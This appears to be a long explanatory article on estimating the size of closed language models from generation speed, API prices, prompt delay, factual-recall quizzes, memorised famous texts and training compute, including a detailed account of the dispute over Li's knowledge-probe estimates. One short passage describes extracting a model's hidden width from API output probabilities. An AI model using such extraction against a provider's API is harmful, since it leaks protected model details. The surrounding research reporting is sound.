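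Erdil derives a rule of thumb that a dense model's generation speed is inversely proportional to the square root of its parameter count. Starting from 400 tokens a second for Llama 3 8B, the rule predicts 135 for a 70-billion-parameter model and 56 for a 405-billion-parameter model, consistent with leading providers' speeds in 2024. Google's PaLM models also fit the rule, taking 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token at 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Erdil warns against reading too much into the agreement because the simple model behind the rule leaves out several effects that seem to cancel.

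Under this rule, the estimated parameter count is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. If a busy server halves a model's measured speed, the estimate will be four times too high.

Erdil's model also shows how easily a hidden technique can be mistaken for a smaller parameter count. Even with 8-bit weights, his full model couldn't reproduce the speed and price of the leading provider of Llama 3 70B until he added speculative decoding. Because he knew Llama's size, he could infer that the provider was probably using speculative decoding or something similar. For a closed model of unknown size, a smaller parameter count would explain the same speed and price equally well.

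### Fitting a curve to API prices

One can also estimate a closed model's size without modelling the hardware, by using the relationship between price and size among models whose parameter counts are public. *Estimating the Scale of Closed-Source Large Language Models from API Pricing* (Premoli, Foà and Bertolotti, June 2026) fits such a regression. Its data come from the 20 April 2026 version of LLM Stats, a database of about 276 models that lists parameter counts and prices where available. The regression uses input prices because reasoning models complicate output prices.

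The correlation between parameter count and input price was 0.45, and a straight line on logarithmic scales explained 46% of the variation in price. For each year separately, the correlation rose from 0.38 in 2024 to 0.80 in 2026, and the fitted lines explained between 45% and 58% of the variation. In every year, price increased less than proportionally with size.

The estimates for closed models are much larger than other evidence suggests:

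| Model | Input price per million tokens | Estimated parameters | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $5.00 | 45.87 trillion | 14–150 trillion |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $3.00 | 16.53 trillion | 5–54 trillion |
| GPT-5.4 | $2.50 | 11.48 trillion | 3.5–38 trillion |
| GPT-5.2 | $1.75 | 74.43 trillion | 10–530 trillion |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | $21.00 | 144,560 trillion | 20,302–1,029,328 trillion |
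| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.50 | 1.64 trillion | 0.23–11.65 trillion |

Premoli and colleagues reject the GPT-5.2 Pro figure because no other model in their data was that expensive. But the Opus 4.6 figure has the same problem. At 46 trillion parameters, it is nearly 30 times the total for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and far beyond the size of typical open-weight models. In his December 2024 article, Erdil calculated that a 100-trillion-parameter version of GPT-4 would cost about $3,000 per million output tokens to serve on the hardware of the time. Anthropic charges $25 for the same number of output tokens from Opus 4.6. Better chips and a sparser design could close some of that gap, but hardly all of it.

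Part of the problem is how these estimates convert price into size. In the 2026 fit, price grows with roughly the square root of the parameter count, so inverting the fit makes estimated size grow with roughly the square of the price. In the 2025 fit, it grows with roughly the cube. As a result, GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, appears more than six times as large as GPT-5.4, even though GPT-5.4 was released three months later at a higher price. Inverting the fit is also the wrong way to predict size when the fit is loose. A regression of size on price using the same 2026 data would have an exponent of about 1.2 (the share of variance explained, 0.58, divided by 0.5) instead of 2, so doubling the price would multiply the estimated size by 2.2 instead of 4.

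Differences in profit margin add further error. The regression shows that larger models tend to cost more, but it doesn't show whether a particular model's price is high because of its size or its markup. Competition holds down the price of open-weight models, which any company can serve, while only the developer and its partners can sell a closed one. If Anthropic's markup were five times the typical markup in the sample, squaring the price would inflate the estimate by a factor of 25, and correcting for this would reduce it from 46 trillion parameters to 1.8 trillion.

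### Comparing Claude Opus with a model of known size

The bandwidth formula requires knowing the hardware, but we can try to get around this by comparing the model with another one on the same cloud service. According to OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, Amazon's Bedrock service generated about 57.4 tokens a second for Claude Opus 4.5 and 1,748 for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Since gpt-oss-120b has 5.1 billion active parameters at about half a byte each, its speed implies that the chips read at least 1,748 × 5.1 billion × 0.5 bytes, or 4,457 gigabytes, a second. Dividing by 57.4 gives about 78 gigabytes of active parameters for Opus 4.5, which would be 78 billion parameters at one byte each or 155 billion at half a byte.

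This calculation assumes, with little reason, that Amazon gives both models the same total bandwidth. A larger model may run on more chips or different ones, and speculative decoding may help one model more than the other. Erdil's work also suggests that latency limits very fast generation more than bandwidth does. If so, the true bandwidth behind gpt-oss-120b is higher than 4,457 gigabytes a second, and the figure for Opus is too low.

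The choice of rule matters even more, and it almost entirely determines the result when the reference model is so much faster than the target. Gpt-oss-120b is about 30 times as fast as Opus 4.5. If speed is inversely proportional to active parameters, Opus has about 30 times as many, or 155 billion at equal precision. If speed instead falls with the square root of size, as in Erdil's rule for dense models, Opus has about 930 times as many, or 4.7 trillion. That second figure is not a serious estimate, because gpt-oss-120b is a mixture-of-experts model. An open-weight model running at close to 57 tokens a second on the same hardware would be a much better comparison.

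Opus 4.6, the next version, costs the same as Opus 4.5. If it is also about the same size, the price regression and the throughput calculation can both be right only if the model has roughly 300 to 600 total parameters for every active one. The ratio for DeepSeek-V4-Pro is 33, so at least one of the two methods must be badly wrong.

### What the delay before the first token reveals

A chip can process all the tokens of a prompt together, so it reads each parameter far less often per token than it does during generation. When the prompt is long, arithmetic takes most of the processing time. The delay before the first output token therefore provides different information from the generation speed.

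In 2026, Epoch AI measured this delay for prompts of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens. The researchers noticed that OpenAI doubled its input price for prompts above 272,000 tokens while Anthropic charged the same rate at any length, and wondered whether the models' delays would differ in the same way. They switched off reasoning, asked each model to reply with the single word "OK", and shuffled the order of the prompt lengths so that busy periods would not distort the pattern. They then fitted

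$$\text{delay} = \alpha + \beta x + \gamma x^2$$

where *x* is the prompt length in millions of tokens. If every token attends to all the earlier ones, the work of comparing them grows with the square of the prompt length and γ is positive. If a model limits these comparisons, the curve is closer to a straight line.

| Model | Fitted γ | Extra delay for 10,000 more tokens, at 100,000 | The same, at 1 million |
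|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.0 | 0.071 s | 0.216 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10.4 | 0.136 s | 0.324 s |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −0.2 | 0.129 s | 0.129 s |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.6 | 0.218 s | 0.218 s |

Epoch used straight-line fits for the Claude delays in the last two columns. The upward curve for both GPT-5.6 models is clear, and it remained with each of three ways of handling random delays. Sonnet 5 is very close to linear. The evidence for Opus 5 is weaker than its place in the table suggests, because its measurements were noisy and the 95% interval for γ runs from −6.3 to 9.7, which includes Terra's value.

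Epoch concludes that the two companies probably made different choices about attention. The open-weight models Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5, for example, flatten the curve by using full attention in only one layer out of four, which cuts the quadratic term to a quarter.

This is evidence about architecture, but it reveals little about size. The quadratic term depends on the number of full-attention layers and the width of their attention, while most parameters in a large mixture-of-experts model are in the experts. A developer could double the number of experts without changing γ. Epoch later measured γ at 11.7 for GPT-6 Sol and 4.8 for GPT-6.1 Sol, a fall of 59%. This suggests a change in attention or in how OpenAI serves the model, but it does not show that GPT-6.1 Sol is smaller.

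The linear term, β, looks more promising, because the arithmetic per prompt token is roughly proportional to active parameters. In the straight-line fits, Opus 5 takes about 1.7 times as long per prompt token as Sonnet 5. If both ran on equal numbers of the same chips with equal efficiency, Opus would have about 1.7 times as many active parameters. But Anthropic could well give its larger model more chips, in which case the true ratio would be higher.

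### Why total parameters remain open

The hardware has to read a model's active parameters from memory to produce a token, so the generation speed and the hardware's memory bandwidth set an upper limit on how many active parameters the model can have. In a mixture-of-experts model, whether the other parameters add to the reading time depends on how many users the provider serves together.

With one user, the chips read only the experts that the current token needs. With many users, different tokens need different experts. If the model uses one expert in *s* for each token and the choices are independent, Erdil shows that a batch of *b* tokens uses this share of the experts on average:

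$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{s}\right)^b$$

DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 6 of its 384 routed experts per token, so *s* is 64. A batch of 64 tokens uses about 64% of the experts. A batch of 256 uses about 98%, so at that size the chips read nearly all the parameters in every pass.

Speed does not reliably reveal the total parameter count, because a model with several times as many experts could run at about the same speed, given enough customers. The provider can spread the experts over more chips, each of which reads only its own share. Erdil finds that this adds little communication, because each token's data has to reach only the few chips that hold the experts it needs. The extra chips also serve more users, which keeps the cost per token down.

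Two open-weight models illustrate this. Mixtral 8x22B has 141 billion total parameters and 39 billion active ones, while DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion and 37 billion. Erdil's model puts their most economical speeds close together, at 128 and 116 tokens a second. DeepSeek-V3 needs 54 chips and Mixtral 23, but a customer would have no way of seeing that. (The comparison slightly flatters DeepSeek-V3, whose parameters take one byte each instead of two.)

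To estimate the total parameter count, an outsider needs a quantity that depends on storage, such as the hardware's memory, which has to hold all the parameters. *2025 Frontier Model Sizes* assumes that developers prefer models that just fit within one group of tightly connected chips, since spreading a model over several groups is less efficient. Its guesses are 3–5 trillion total parameters for Gemini 2.5 Pro on Google hardware with 8 terabytes of memory, 2–4 trillion for Claude Opus 4 on Amazon hardware with 6 terabytes, and 1–2 trillion for GPT-5's thinking model on servers with about 1.1 terabytes.

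The GPT-5 guess departs from the assumption, because a model near the top of that range would not fit in 1.1 terabytes alongside its attention cache, even at half a byte per parameter. The argument is that older servers were too small for a frontier model, so the developer had to accept the loss of efficiency. The other two guesses depend on knowing which chips each company uses and on the company choosing a model large enough to fill their memory. A developer could put a much smaller model on the same hardware to leave room for more users' caches.

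## Estimating size from what a model remembers

A model stores some of what it learned in every parameter, including those it rarely uses. Testing its knowledge is therefore a way to estimate its total parameter count, which can't be determined from its speed and price. The approach grew out of a simpler idea, that test scores show how large a model is.

### Matching benchmark scores to known sizes

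After publishing GPT-3, OpenAI sold access to four models called Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci without saying how large they were. But the GPT-3 paper gave benchmark scores for all eight sizes of the model. In 2021, the volunteer research group EleutherAI ran some of the same benchmarks on the four API models and looked for the closest match among the published scores. The table shows two of the benchmarks: HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage, and LAMBADA, in which it supplies a passage's last word.

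| API model | HellaSwag | LAMBADA | Closest GPT-3 model | Its HellaSwag | Its LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 43.4% | 51.6% | 350 million | 43.6% | 54.3% |
| Babbage | 54.5% | 62.4% | 1.3 billion | 54.7% | 63.6% |
| Curie | 68.5% | 68.5% | 6.7 billion | 67.4% | 70.3% |
| Davinci | 78.1% | 74.8% | 175 billion | 78.9% | 76.2% |

The matches are close but not exact. EleutherAI attributed the gaps to small differences in how the tests were run and to further fine-tuning that OpenAI had probably done on its API models. It called the evidence suggestive rather than ironclad.

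The method worked because OpenAI had trained all eight GPT-3 models in much the same way on the same number of tokens, so little varied except size. It fails across generations because developers learned to get the same scores from far fewer parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites an estimate that capability per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months. At that rate, estimating a new model's size from year-old models with the same scores would give a figure about 11 times too large. GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4, so this method would have implied that it was larger, but Erdil estimates that it is about an eighth of GPT-4's size.

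The problem is worst for tests of reasoning. Li finds that open-weight models of a given size gained about 2 percentage points a month on GPQA Diamond, which asks graduate-level science questions. They gained 0.58 points a month on MMLU, a broader exam-style test, and only 0.03 on SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions, although the SimpleQA figure comes from just ten models. Factual recall therefore looks like a steadier guide to size than reasoning.

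### How many facts a parameter can hold

A model can learn a more efficient way to reason, but it can't work out the year in which a small museum opened. It has to store the answer. Li cites two measurements of how much fits in a parameter. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li got about 2 bits per parameter using invented facts, and John Morris and colleagues got about 3.6. (One bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question.)

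A founding year between 1500 and 2025 is one of about 500 possibilities, so storing it takes about 9 bits, or 2.5 to 4.5 parameters at 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter. A model that stored a billion such dates would need at least 2.5 to 4.5 billion parameters for them.

Nobody can ask a model a billion questions, so a practical test gives only a tiny lower bound on its size. The answers to 1,400 founding-year questions contain about 12,600 bits, which would fit in 6,300 parameters. Estimating trillions of parameters from a short quiz requires a further assumption about which facts models learn. Training text repeats popular facts far more often than obscure ones, and larger models remember facts that are more obscure. A series of increasingly obscure questions can therefore show roughly how obscure a fact must be before a model fails to recall it. Comparing that point with the same point for models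 of known size gives a statistical estimate of the model's size, not a strict bound.

A model's parameter count limits how much it can store, but a large model may store less than its limit if its developer trained it on little obscure text. Broad factual recall is therefore better evidence that a model is large than patchy recall is that it is small.

### Li's 1,400 questions

Li, who works at Pine AI, published the first version of the paper in April 2026 and has since revised it. The test uses six reference models of increasing ability to sort 1,400 questions into seven tiers of 200. A question belongs to a model's tier if that model answers it correctly and the next weaker one does not. The last column below gives the revised version's figures for how fast accuracy rises with size among open-weight models.

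| Tier | Reference model | Example question | Gain per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Capital of Norway | 7.2 points |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | Composer of the *Enigma Variations* | 14.4 points |
| 3 | Qwen 3 32B | Founding year of Hunan Normal University | 27.5 points |
| 4 | Qwen 3 235B | Founding year of Lawrence Heritage State Park | 29.7 points |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion) | Founding year of Eliot, Maine | 22.4 points |
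| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (closed) | Founding year of Universitas Imelda Medan | 7.7 points |
| 7 | None answers correctly | Country in which Tadekho Hill lies | 2.2 points |

GPT-5 wrote 401 of the questions, but about 82% of its suggestions fell in the two easiest tiers whatever difficulty Li requested, because a model can't write questions about facts it hasn't memorized. For the harder tiers, Li drew 557 questions from the public database Wikidata and 345 from records of computer scientists. To answer a question about a researcher, a model must give the person's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author. Naming only the field earns half marks, which limits the reward for guessing a common field. Li left out machine-learning researchers, about whom language models recall an unusual amount.

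### From accuracy to parameters

For 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, Li fits a straight line:

$$A = 0.159 \log_{10} N + 0.242$$

Here *A* is the share of correct answers, averaged over the seven tiers, and *N* is the number of total parameters in billions. A tenfold increase in size adds 15.9 percentage points. To estimate the size of a closed model, Li inverts the formula:

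$$N = 10^{(A - 0.242)/0.159}$$

GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, which gives 10^3.67 billion, or about 4.7 trillion parameters.

Because accuracy is in the exponent, a small change in the score has a large effect on the estimate. Five percentage points multiply or divide it by

$$10^{0.05/0.159} \approx 2.1$$

Li removed 89 ambiguous or faulty questions before the final fit, leaving 1,311, so about 65 answers are enough to double an estimate.

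Li tested the line by leaving out one open-weight model at a time, refitting, and estimating the missing model's size. The median error was a factor of 1.48. The estimates were within a factor of 2 for 72% of the models and within a factor of 3 for 86%, and Li's 90% prediction interval extends a factor of 3.2 in each direction. The largest misses were NVIDIA's Nemotron-70B, estimated at about 490 billion parameters, and Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion but was estimated at about 18 billion.

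The method's error rates are probably higher than this for closed models. Li excluded some open-weight models from the fit because they refused too many questions or later training had damaged their recall, and closed models can have the same problems. The sample also includes related models, so when one model is held out for testing, a close relative often remains in the data used for the fit.

A model's behaviour can badly distort an estimate of its size. With reasoning switched off, DeepSeek-V4-Pro is estimated at about a tenth of its actual size. Switching reasoning on leaves the parameter count unchanged but raises accuracy by 17.3 points, which multiplies the estimate by about 12. The average gain across 30 such on/off pairs was only 2.3 points, but outsiders cannot tell whether a closed model is typical.

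Two other checks support the basic idea. Among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explain 67% of the variation in accuracy and active parameters explain 41%, though part of that gap may arise because active counts vary less between models. Older open-weight models also seem to remain valid reference points. In a sample of 100 models, accuracy at a given size rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and far below the 1.29 points that the 3.5-month doubling would imply. Even a rise of 0.33 points a month, the top of the 95% interval, would inflate a size estimate by a factor of only about 1.8 for each year between the closed model and its reference models.

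The revised estimates for some leading closed models are:

| Model | Accuracy | Estimated parameters | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 4.7 trillion | 1.5–15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.5% | 3.5 trillion | 1.1–11.2 trillion |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5% | 3.0 trillion | 0.9–9.6 trillion |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.2% | 2.2 trillion | 0.7–6.9 trillion |
| Grok-4 | 76.6% | 2.0 trillion | 0.6–6.3 trillion |
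| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 1.1 trillion | 0.3–3.4 trillion |

Li calls these figures "effective knowledge capacity" and expresses them in open-model-equivalent parameters, meaning the size at which a typical open-weight model would score the same. They equal the real parameter count only if the closed model stores and outputs facts about as well as a typical open one. Zhipu's GLM models, for example, score as well as typical open models about three times their size. The method would overestimate the size of a closed model trained on similarly good data.

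### The dispute over GPT-5.5

The first version of Li's paper estimated that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 3.2 to 29 trillion. That version scored a correct answer as 1, a refusal as 0 and a wrong answer as −1, so that guessing would do little to raise a model's score.

Two outside researchers reran the code and found that it replaced a model's average score for a tier with zero whenever that score was negative, although the paper said it did not. Suppose a small model gets 10 of the 200 questions in tier 6 right, refuses 40 and gets 150 wrong. Its score should be (10 − 150) / 200, or −0.7, but the code would record 0. This helped small models most, because they more often give wrong answers instead of refusing. It narrowed the gap between small and large models and so made the fitted line flatter.

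With a flatter line, the same difference in accuracy implies a larger difference in size. Ten extra points of accuracy multiplied the estimate by 4.8 in the first version, compared with 2.3 in the researchers' corrected fit.

The researchers also removed 131 questions that they considered ambiguous or wrong, most of them about computer scientists who share a name with another researcher. With both changes, the estimate for GPT-5.5 was 1.46 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. The corrected line fitted the open-weight models less well, explaining 81.5% of the variation instead of 91.7%, and the 90% interval widened from a factor of 3.0 in each direction to a factor of 5.7. The researchers took the large change as evidence that the method is unreliable, and didn't present 1.46 trillion as the true size.

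Estimates for Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters, suggest that the caution was justified. The original method overestimated its size at 3.1 trillion, while the corrected method underestimated it, by a smaller margin, at 0.68 trillion.

Li accepted the criticism and published estimates for GPT-5.5 under different choices. Some used all the open-weight models for the fit and others only the mixture-of-experts models:

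| Score for a wrong answer | Negative tier scores | Fitted to all open models | Fitted to mixture-of-experts models only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cannot occur | 7.6 trillion | 10.4 trillion |
| −0.5 | Raised to zero | 8.3 trillion | 8.4 trillion |
| −0.5 | Kept | 3.1 trillion | 4.2 trillion |
| −1 | Raised to zero | 8.8 trillion | 7.8 trillion |
| −1 | Kept | 1.9 trillion | 2.6 trillion |

The original method estimated 8.8 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 without extended reasoning. The headline figure of 9.7 trillion came from the higher-scoring setting. Li conceded that a single number had been misleading and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. The paper, code and data had taken about four days to produce with AI agents, and nobody had reviewed them before publication.

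In the revision, Li scores wrong answers as zero. Tier scores then can't be negative, so it no longer matters whether the code floors them. This rule gives an estimate of 4.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5, with an interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Li argues that the rule leaves nothing to tune. That helps guard against choosing settings that produce an impressive answer, but it doesn't show that the estimate is right. With a penalty of −1 and no flooring, the revised data still give 1.5 trillion.

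In Li's reply, the same zero-penalty rule had given 7.6 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5. Removing the 89 flagged questions moved individual frontier estimates by less than 5%, so most of the drop from 7.6 to 4.7 trillion must come from other changes to the data or the set of open models. Both versions of the line explain about 91% of the variation among open-weight models, whose sizes are known, but their estimates for GPT-5.5 differ by a factor of 1.6.

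Each published interval measures only how far open-weight models scatter around one line under one scoring rule, so it leaves out this uncertainty. The original interval excluded the researchers' estimate of 1.46 trillion, even though both analyses started from the same model answers. The revised range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion is therefore too narrow to use as a 90% interval for a forecast.

### Why Claude Opus seems to shrink

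Li's estimates for successive Claude Opus models, without extended reasoning, rise and then fall sharply:

| Model | Accuracy | Estimated parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.1% | 892 billion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.5% | 1.3 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.6% | 538 billion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 236 billion |

Li attributes the fall to the later models declining to answer more often, which the test scores the same as ignorance. The researcher questions even include an instruction to say so if the model doesn't know the person. Something similar happened earlier in the Claude Sonnet line. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15% of the tier 5 questions and scored 72.6% overall, while Sonnet 4 refused 85% of them and scored 51.1%. Converted into parameters, the difference in overall score would make Sonnet 4 about 22 times smaller than its predecessor, which is hard to believe.

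Penalising wrong answers reverses much of the effect but introduces a different bias. When a wrong answer loses two points, the estimate for Opus 4.7 rises from 538 billion to 1.5 trillion parameters, while the estimate for GPT-4.1 falls from 2.2 to 1.3 trillion. On the hardest tiers, 98–99% of GPT-4.1's failures are wrong answers rather than refusals, so without a penalty, every lucky guess raises its estimate. No scoring rule treats models that usually guess and models that often refuse equally, so an estimated difference in size between two companies' models may instead reflect how often they guess.

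None of this proves that Anthropic kept the Opus models the same size between versions, since a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered correctly. Li has another relevant test, which takes obscure questions that two models both answer wrongly and counts how often their wrong answers match. This happens often with models that share parameters and almost never with models trained independently.

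Opus 4 and 4.1 gave the same wrong answer in about eight of nine cases, which fits Anthropic's description of 4.1 as an update to the existing model. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 never did in 15 cases. That is a small sample, but it suggests Anthropic retrained the model or changed it substantially. The model's size may therefore have changed too, but we can't tell from Li's estimates whether it did. The figures for the later Opus models are best read as lower bounds.

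If two models share their parameters, their size estimates should match, which also gives a way to check the estimates without knowing the true size. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro gave the same wrong answer 56% of the time, and their estimates are close, at 2.0 and 2.1 trillion parameters. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro agreed on only 10% of their shared errors, and their estimates are 1.1 and 2.4 trillion. Li reads the low agreement as a sign of a common base model with different later training. If the two models have the same number of parameters, the whole difference between their estimates is error.

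### Estimates above a trillion parameters

Li's only reference points at or above a trillion parameters are DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at 1.6 trillion, and the Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 models, at about 1 trillion. The estimate for GPT-5.5 is nearly three times the largest of these, so it depends on the linear trend continuing beyond the sizes Li could check.

There is reason to doubt that overall accuracy keeps rising by 15.9 points per tenfold increase in size. Frontier models already answer nearly every question in the first three tiers, so any further gain has to come from the other four. Those four would have to gain about 28 points each on average to sustain that rate, but among the open-weight models, tier 6 gains 7.7 points and tier 7 only 2.2.

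The line may not flatten, though. Li expects accuracy on each tier to follow an S-shaped curve, so accuracy on tier 6 could start rising steeply just above a trillion parameters. Li's estimates in that range are too high if overall accuracy rises faster than the line predicts, and too low if it rises more slowly.

The way Li sorted the questions also distorts the estimates at this end. Tier 6 contains the questions that Kimi K2.5 got wrong and Gemini 3.1 Pro got right, so by design Kimi does badly on it and Gemini does well. Li therefore leaves the Gemini 3 models out of the table of closed-model estimates (Gemini 3.1 Pro would have come out at 7.3 trillion parameters). Other closed models may also benefit if their training data resemble Google's more than Moonshot's.

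Data from more open-weight models above a trillion parameters would improve size estimates more than extra questions would. Until the fitted line includes several such models, the evidence that GPT-5.5 knows more obscure facts than DeepSeek-V4-Pro is much stronger than the evidence that GPT-5.5 has three times as many parameters.

### Inferring width from output probabilities

In 2024, researchers found a more direct way to measure a model's width, which is the length of the list of internal numbers it multiplies by a matrix to score every token in its vocabulary before choosing one. The vocabulary is usually much larger than the width, so the scores can vary in only as many independent directions as the width allows. With enough output probabilities from an API, an outsider can reconstruct the scores and count those directions. Providers responded by restricting the features that made this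 possible. Width alone doesn't determine the parameter count, which also depends on the number of layers and, in a mixture-of-experts model, the number and size of the experts.

### Lower bounds from famous texts

Nikolić's May 2026 method also measures what a model remembers, but it uses passages that every large model has probably seen many times. He reasons that if all models had about the same exposure to *Alice in Wonderland*, differences in how well they remember it should mostly reflect size. Nikolić notes that most commercial providers don't expose full output probabilities, so his method uses only the text a model returns.

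The test uses 37 popular texts, including *Hamlet*, the Bible and the US Constitution. Nikolić takes 100 random fragments of each length (4, 8, 10, 12, 16 and 24 words) from each text and asks the model for the next word. He phrases each question five ways and accepts the answer if any reply is right. Four obscure texts provide a baseline for how well the model predicts words it hasn't memorised. Each model gets 123,000 prompts in total.

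This produces 444 numbers per model: its accuracy for each text and length, with and without the baseline subtracted. Nikolić then finds the weighted combination of these numbers that best separates the models from one another, and uses it as the score *z*. For 19 dense open-weight models with 8 to 405 billion parameters, the fitted curve is

$$\theta = 41.18\, e^{0.62z}$$

where θ is the size in billions. The curve explains 95% of the variation in the logarithm of size. When he left out one model at a time, all 19 estimates were within a factor of 2. He therefore halves each estimate to get a lower bound. (The only two models at 405 billion are both versions of Llama 3.1, so there is little independent evidence at the top of the range.)

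His second test compares two models directly. For each text, it averages the difference in their accuracy over the six lengths. If neither model had a real advantage, each of the 37 differences would be equally likely to favour either one, so the test flips their signs in many combinations and checks how often the total is as large as the real one. It treats each text as one unit because a model that knows *Hamlet* well will do well on it at every length. Among the 342 ordered pairs of dense models, the test was correct about 90% of the time when it identified one model as larger, and it found about 90% of the true differences.

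The lower bound on a closed model's size is then half the estimate from the curve or the size of the largest dense model it beats in the direct comparison, whichever is higher.

Nikolić checked these bounds on 16 open-weight mixture-of-experts models. None exceeded the total parameter count he lists for the model, but many were far below it. The bounds ranged from 11% to 86% of the listed size, with a median of about 31%. The bound for DeepSeek-V3.1 was 405 billion parameters out of 670 billion, while the bound for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro was 111 billion out of a trillion.

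One of Nikolić's results contradicts his argument that a mixture-of-experts model can't appear larger than a dense model with the same total number of parameters. He reasons that such a model uses only some of its parameters for each token. But the curve put WizardLM-2 8x22B at 302 billion parameters. Nikolić lists the model at 176 billion (8 × 22), but it is built on Mixtral 8x22B, which has about 141 billion. Even the halved estimate, 151 billion, is slightly above the true size. The bounds depend on a safety margin that worked for 15 of the 16 models, not on a mathematical guarantee.

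The evidence for assuming equal exposure is also weaker than it first appears. Nikolić shows that popular texts rank similarly across models by how easy they are to complete, with an average rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.43 for the obscure texts. But some texts are more predictable than others, which would produce similar rankings even if the models' training data differed. The comparison also includes only four obscure texts, too few to give a stable ranking.

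The table below gives Nikolić's results for some of the 21 closed models alongside Li's revised estimates. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o, the last column comes from putting Li's reported accuracy into his formula.

| Model | Nikolić's curve | Nikolić's lower bound | Li's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 866 billion | 433 billion | 1.3 trillion |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99 billion | 49 billion | 28 billion |
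| Gemini 3 Flash | 638 billion | 405 billion | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 144 billion | 104 billion | 242 billion |
| GPT-5.4 | 163 billion | 111 billion | 1.1 trillion |
| GPT-4.1 | 122 billion | 111 billion | 2.2 trillion |
| GPT-4o | 139 billion | 111 billion | 390 billion |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 96 billion | 104 billion | – |

Within each company's lineup, the bounds mostly follow the expected order, with Opus above Sonnet and Sonnet above Haiku. The direct comparison can't give a bound above 405 billion parameters, because the sample has no larger dense model. Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash all reach that ceiling, so their equal bounds are weak evidence of their relative sizes.

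Models with the same lower bound can differ widely in size. Four of the open-weight mixture-of-experts models got a bound of 111 billion parameters, but their true totals run from 397 billion to 1 trillion. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 got the same bound, and Nikolić suggests that OpenAI has held its models' size fixed and improved them in other ways. The bounds can't support that inference, because the three OpenAI models could differ in size as much as the four open-weight ones.

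Nikolić draws a similar conclusion about Alibaba from the bound of 104 billion parameters for Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, although Alibaba had said an earlier Max model had more than a trillion.

The two methods disagree most about GPT-4.1, for which Li's estimate is 20 times Nikolić's lower bound. Both can be correct, since the true size can be far above a lower bound, but GPT-4.1's tendency to guess probably inflates Li's figure. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Li's estimate is below Nikolić's bound. Li's figures also imply that Haiku 4.5 is about a third of the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku, while Nikolić's bound rises from 35 billion parameters for 3.5 Haiku to 49 billion for Haiku 4.5. Nikolić attributes the apparent fall to refusals. This is plausible because a model should be less likely to refuse to predict the next word of *Peter Pan* than to answer a question about an obscure researcher.

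## Estimating training compute from hardware, spending and benchmark scores

Prices, speeds and quizzes all measure the finished model. Outsiders also use evidence from training, such as the size of the data centre, its power supply and the developer's computing bill, to estimate training compute. They then combine this estimate with a guess at the number of training tokens to estimate active parameters.

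### Counting operations and counting chips

The first standard calculation counts arithmetic operations. For each token, a model multiplies a number by each active parameter and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. In training, it must also work out how each parameter should change, and this takes about twice as much arithmetic again. Epoch AI's *Estimation* therefore counts six operations per active parameter per token:

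$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here *C* is the training compute in FLOP, *N* the number of active parameters and *D* the number of training tokens, counting a token again each time the developer reuses it. GPT-3's published figures give 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens, the estimate is 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The second calculation starts from the hardware:

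$$C = \text{chips} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation} \times \text{time}$$

Utilisation is the chips' actual speed as a share of their peak speed. It is below 100% because the chips lose time waiting for memory and for data from other chips. Epoch considers 30–50% typical for large training runs. Epoch prefers the first calculation when it has the inputs for both, because developers often don't report utilisation.

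Suppose a developer trains a closed model on 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) at 35% utilisation:

$$20{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.35 \times 7.776 \times 10^{6} \approx 5.4 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}$$

At 30% utilisation the estimate would be 4.7 × 10²⁵, and at 50% it would be 7.8 × 10²⁵. That range is narrow for this subject, so an outsider who knows the chips and the dates can estimate compute quite well.

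Estimating size from compute is harder. Rearranging the first formula gives *N* = *C* / (6*D*). The model would have about 450 billion active parameters if the developer used 20 trillion training tokens, or about 225 billion if it used 40 trillion. The total parameter count is even less certain. It would be about 0.8 trillion with the smaller active count and Mixtral 8x7B's ratio of 3.6 total parameters per active one, or about 15 trillion with the larger active count and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ratio of 33.

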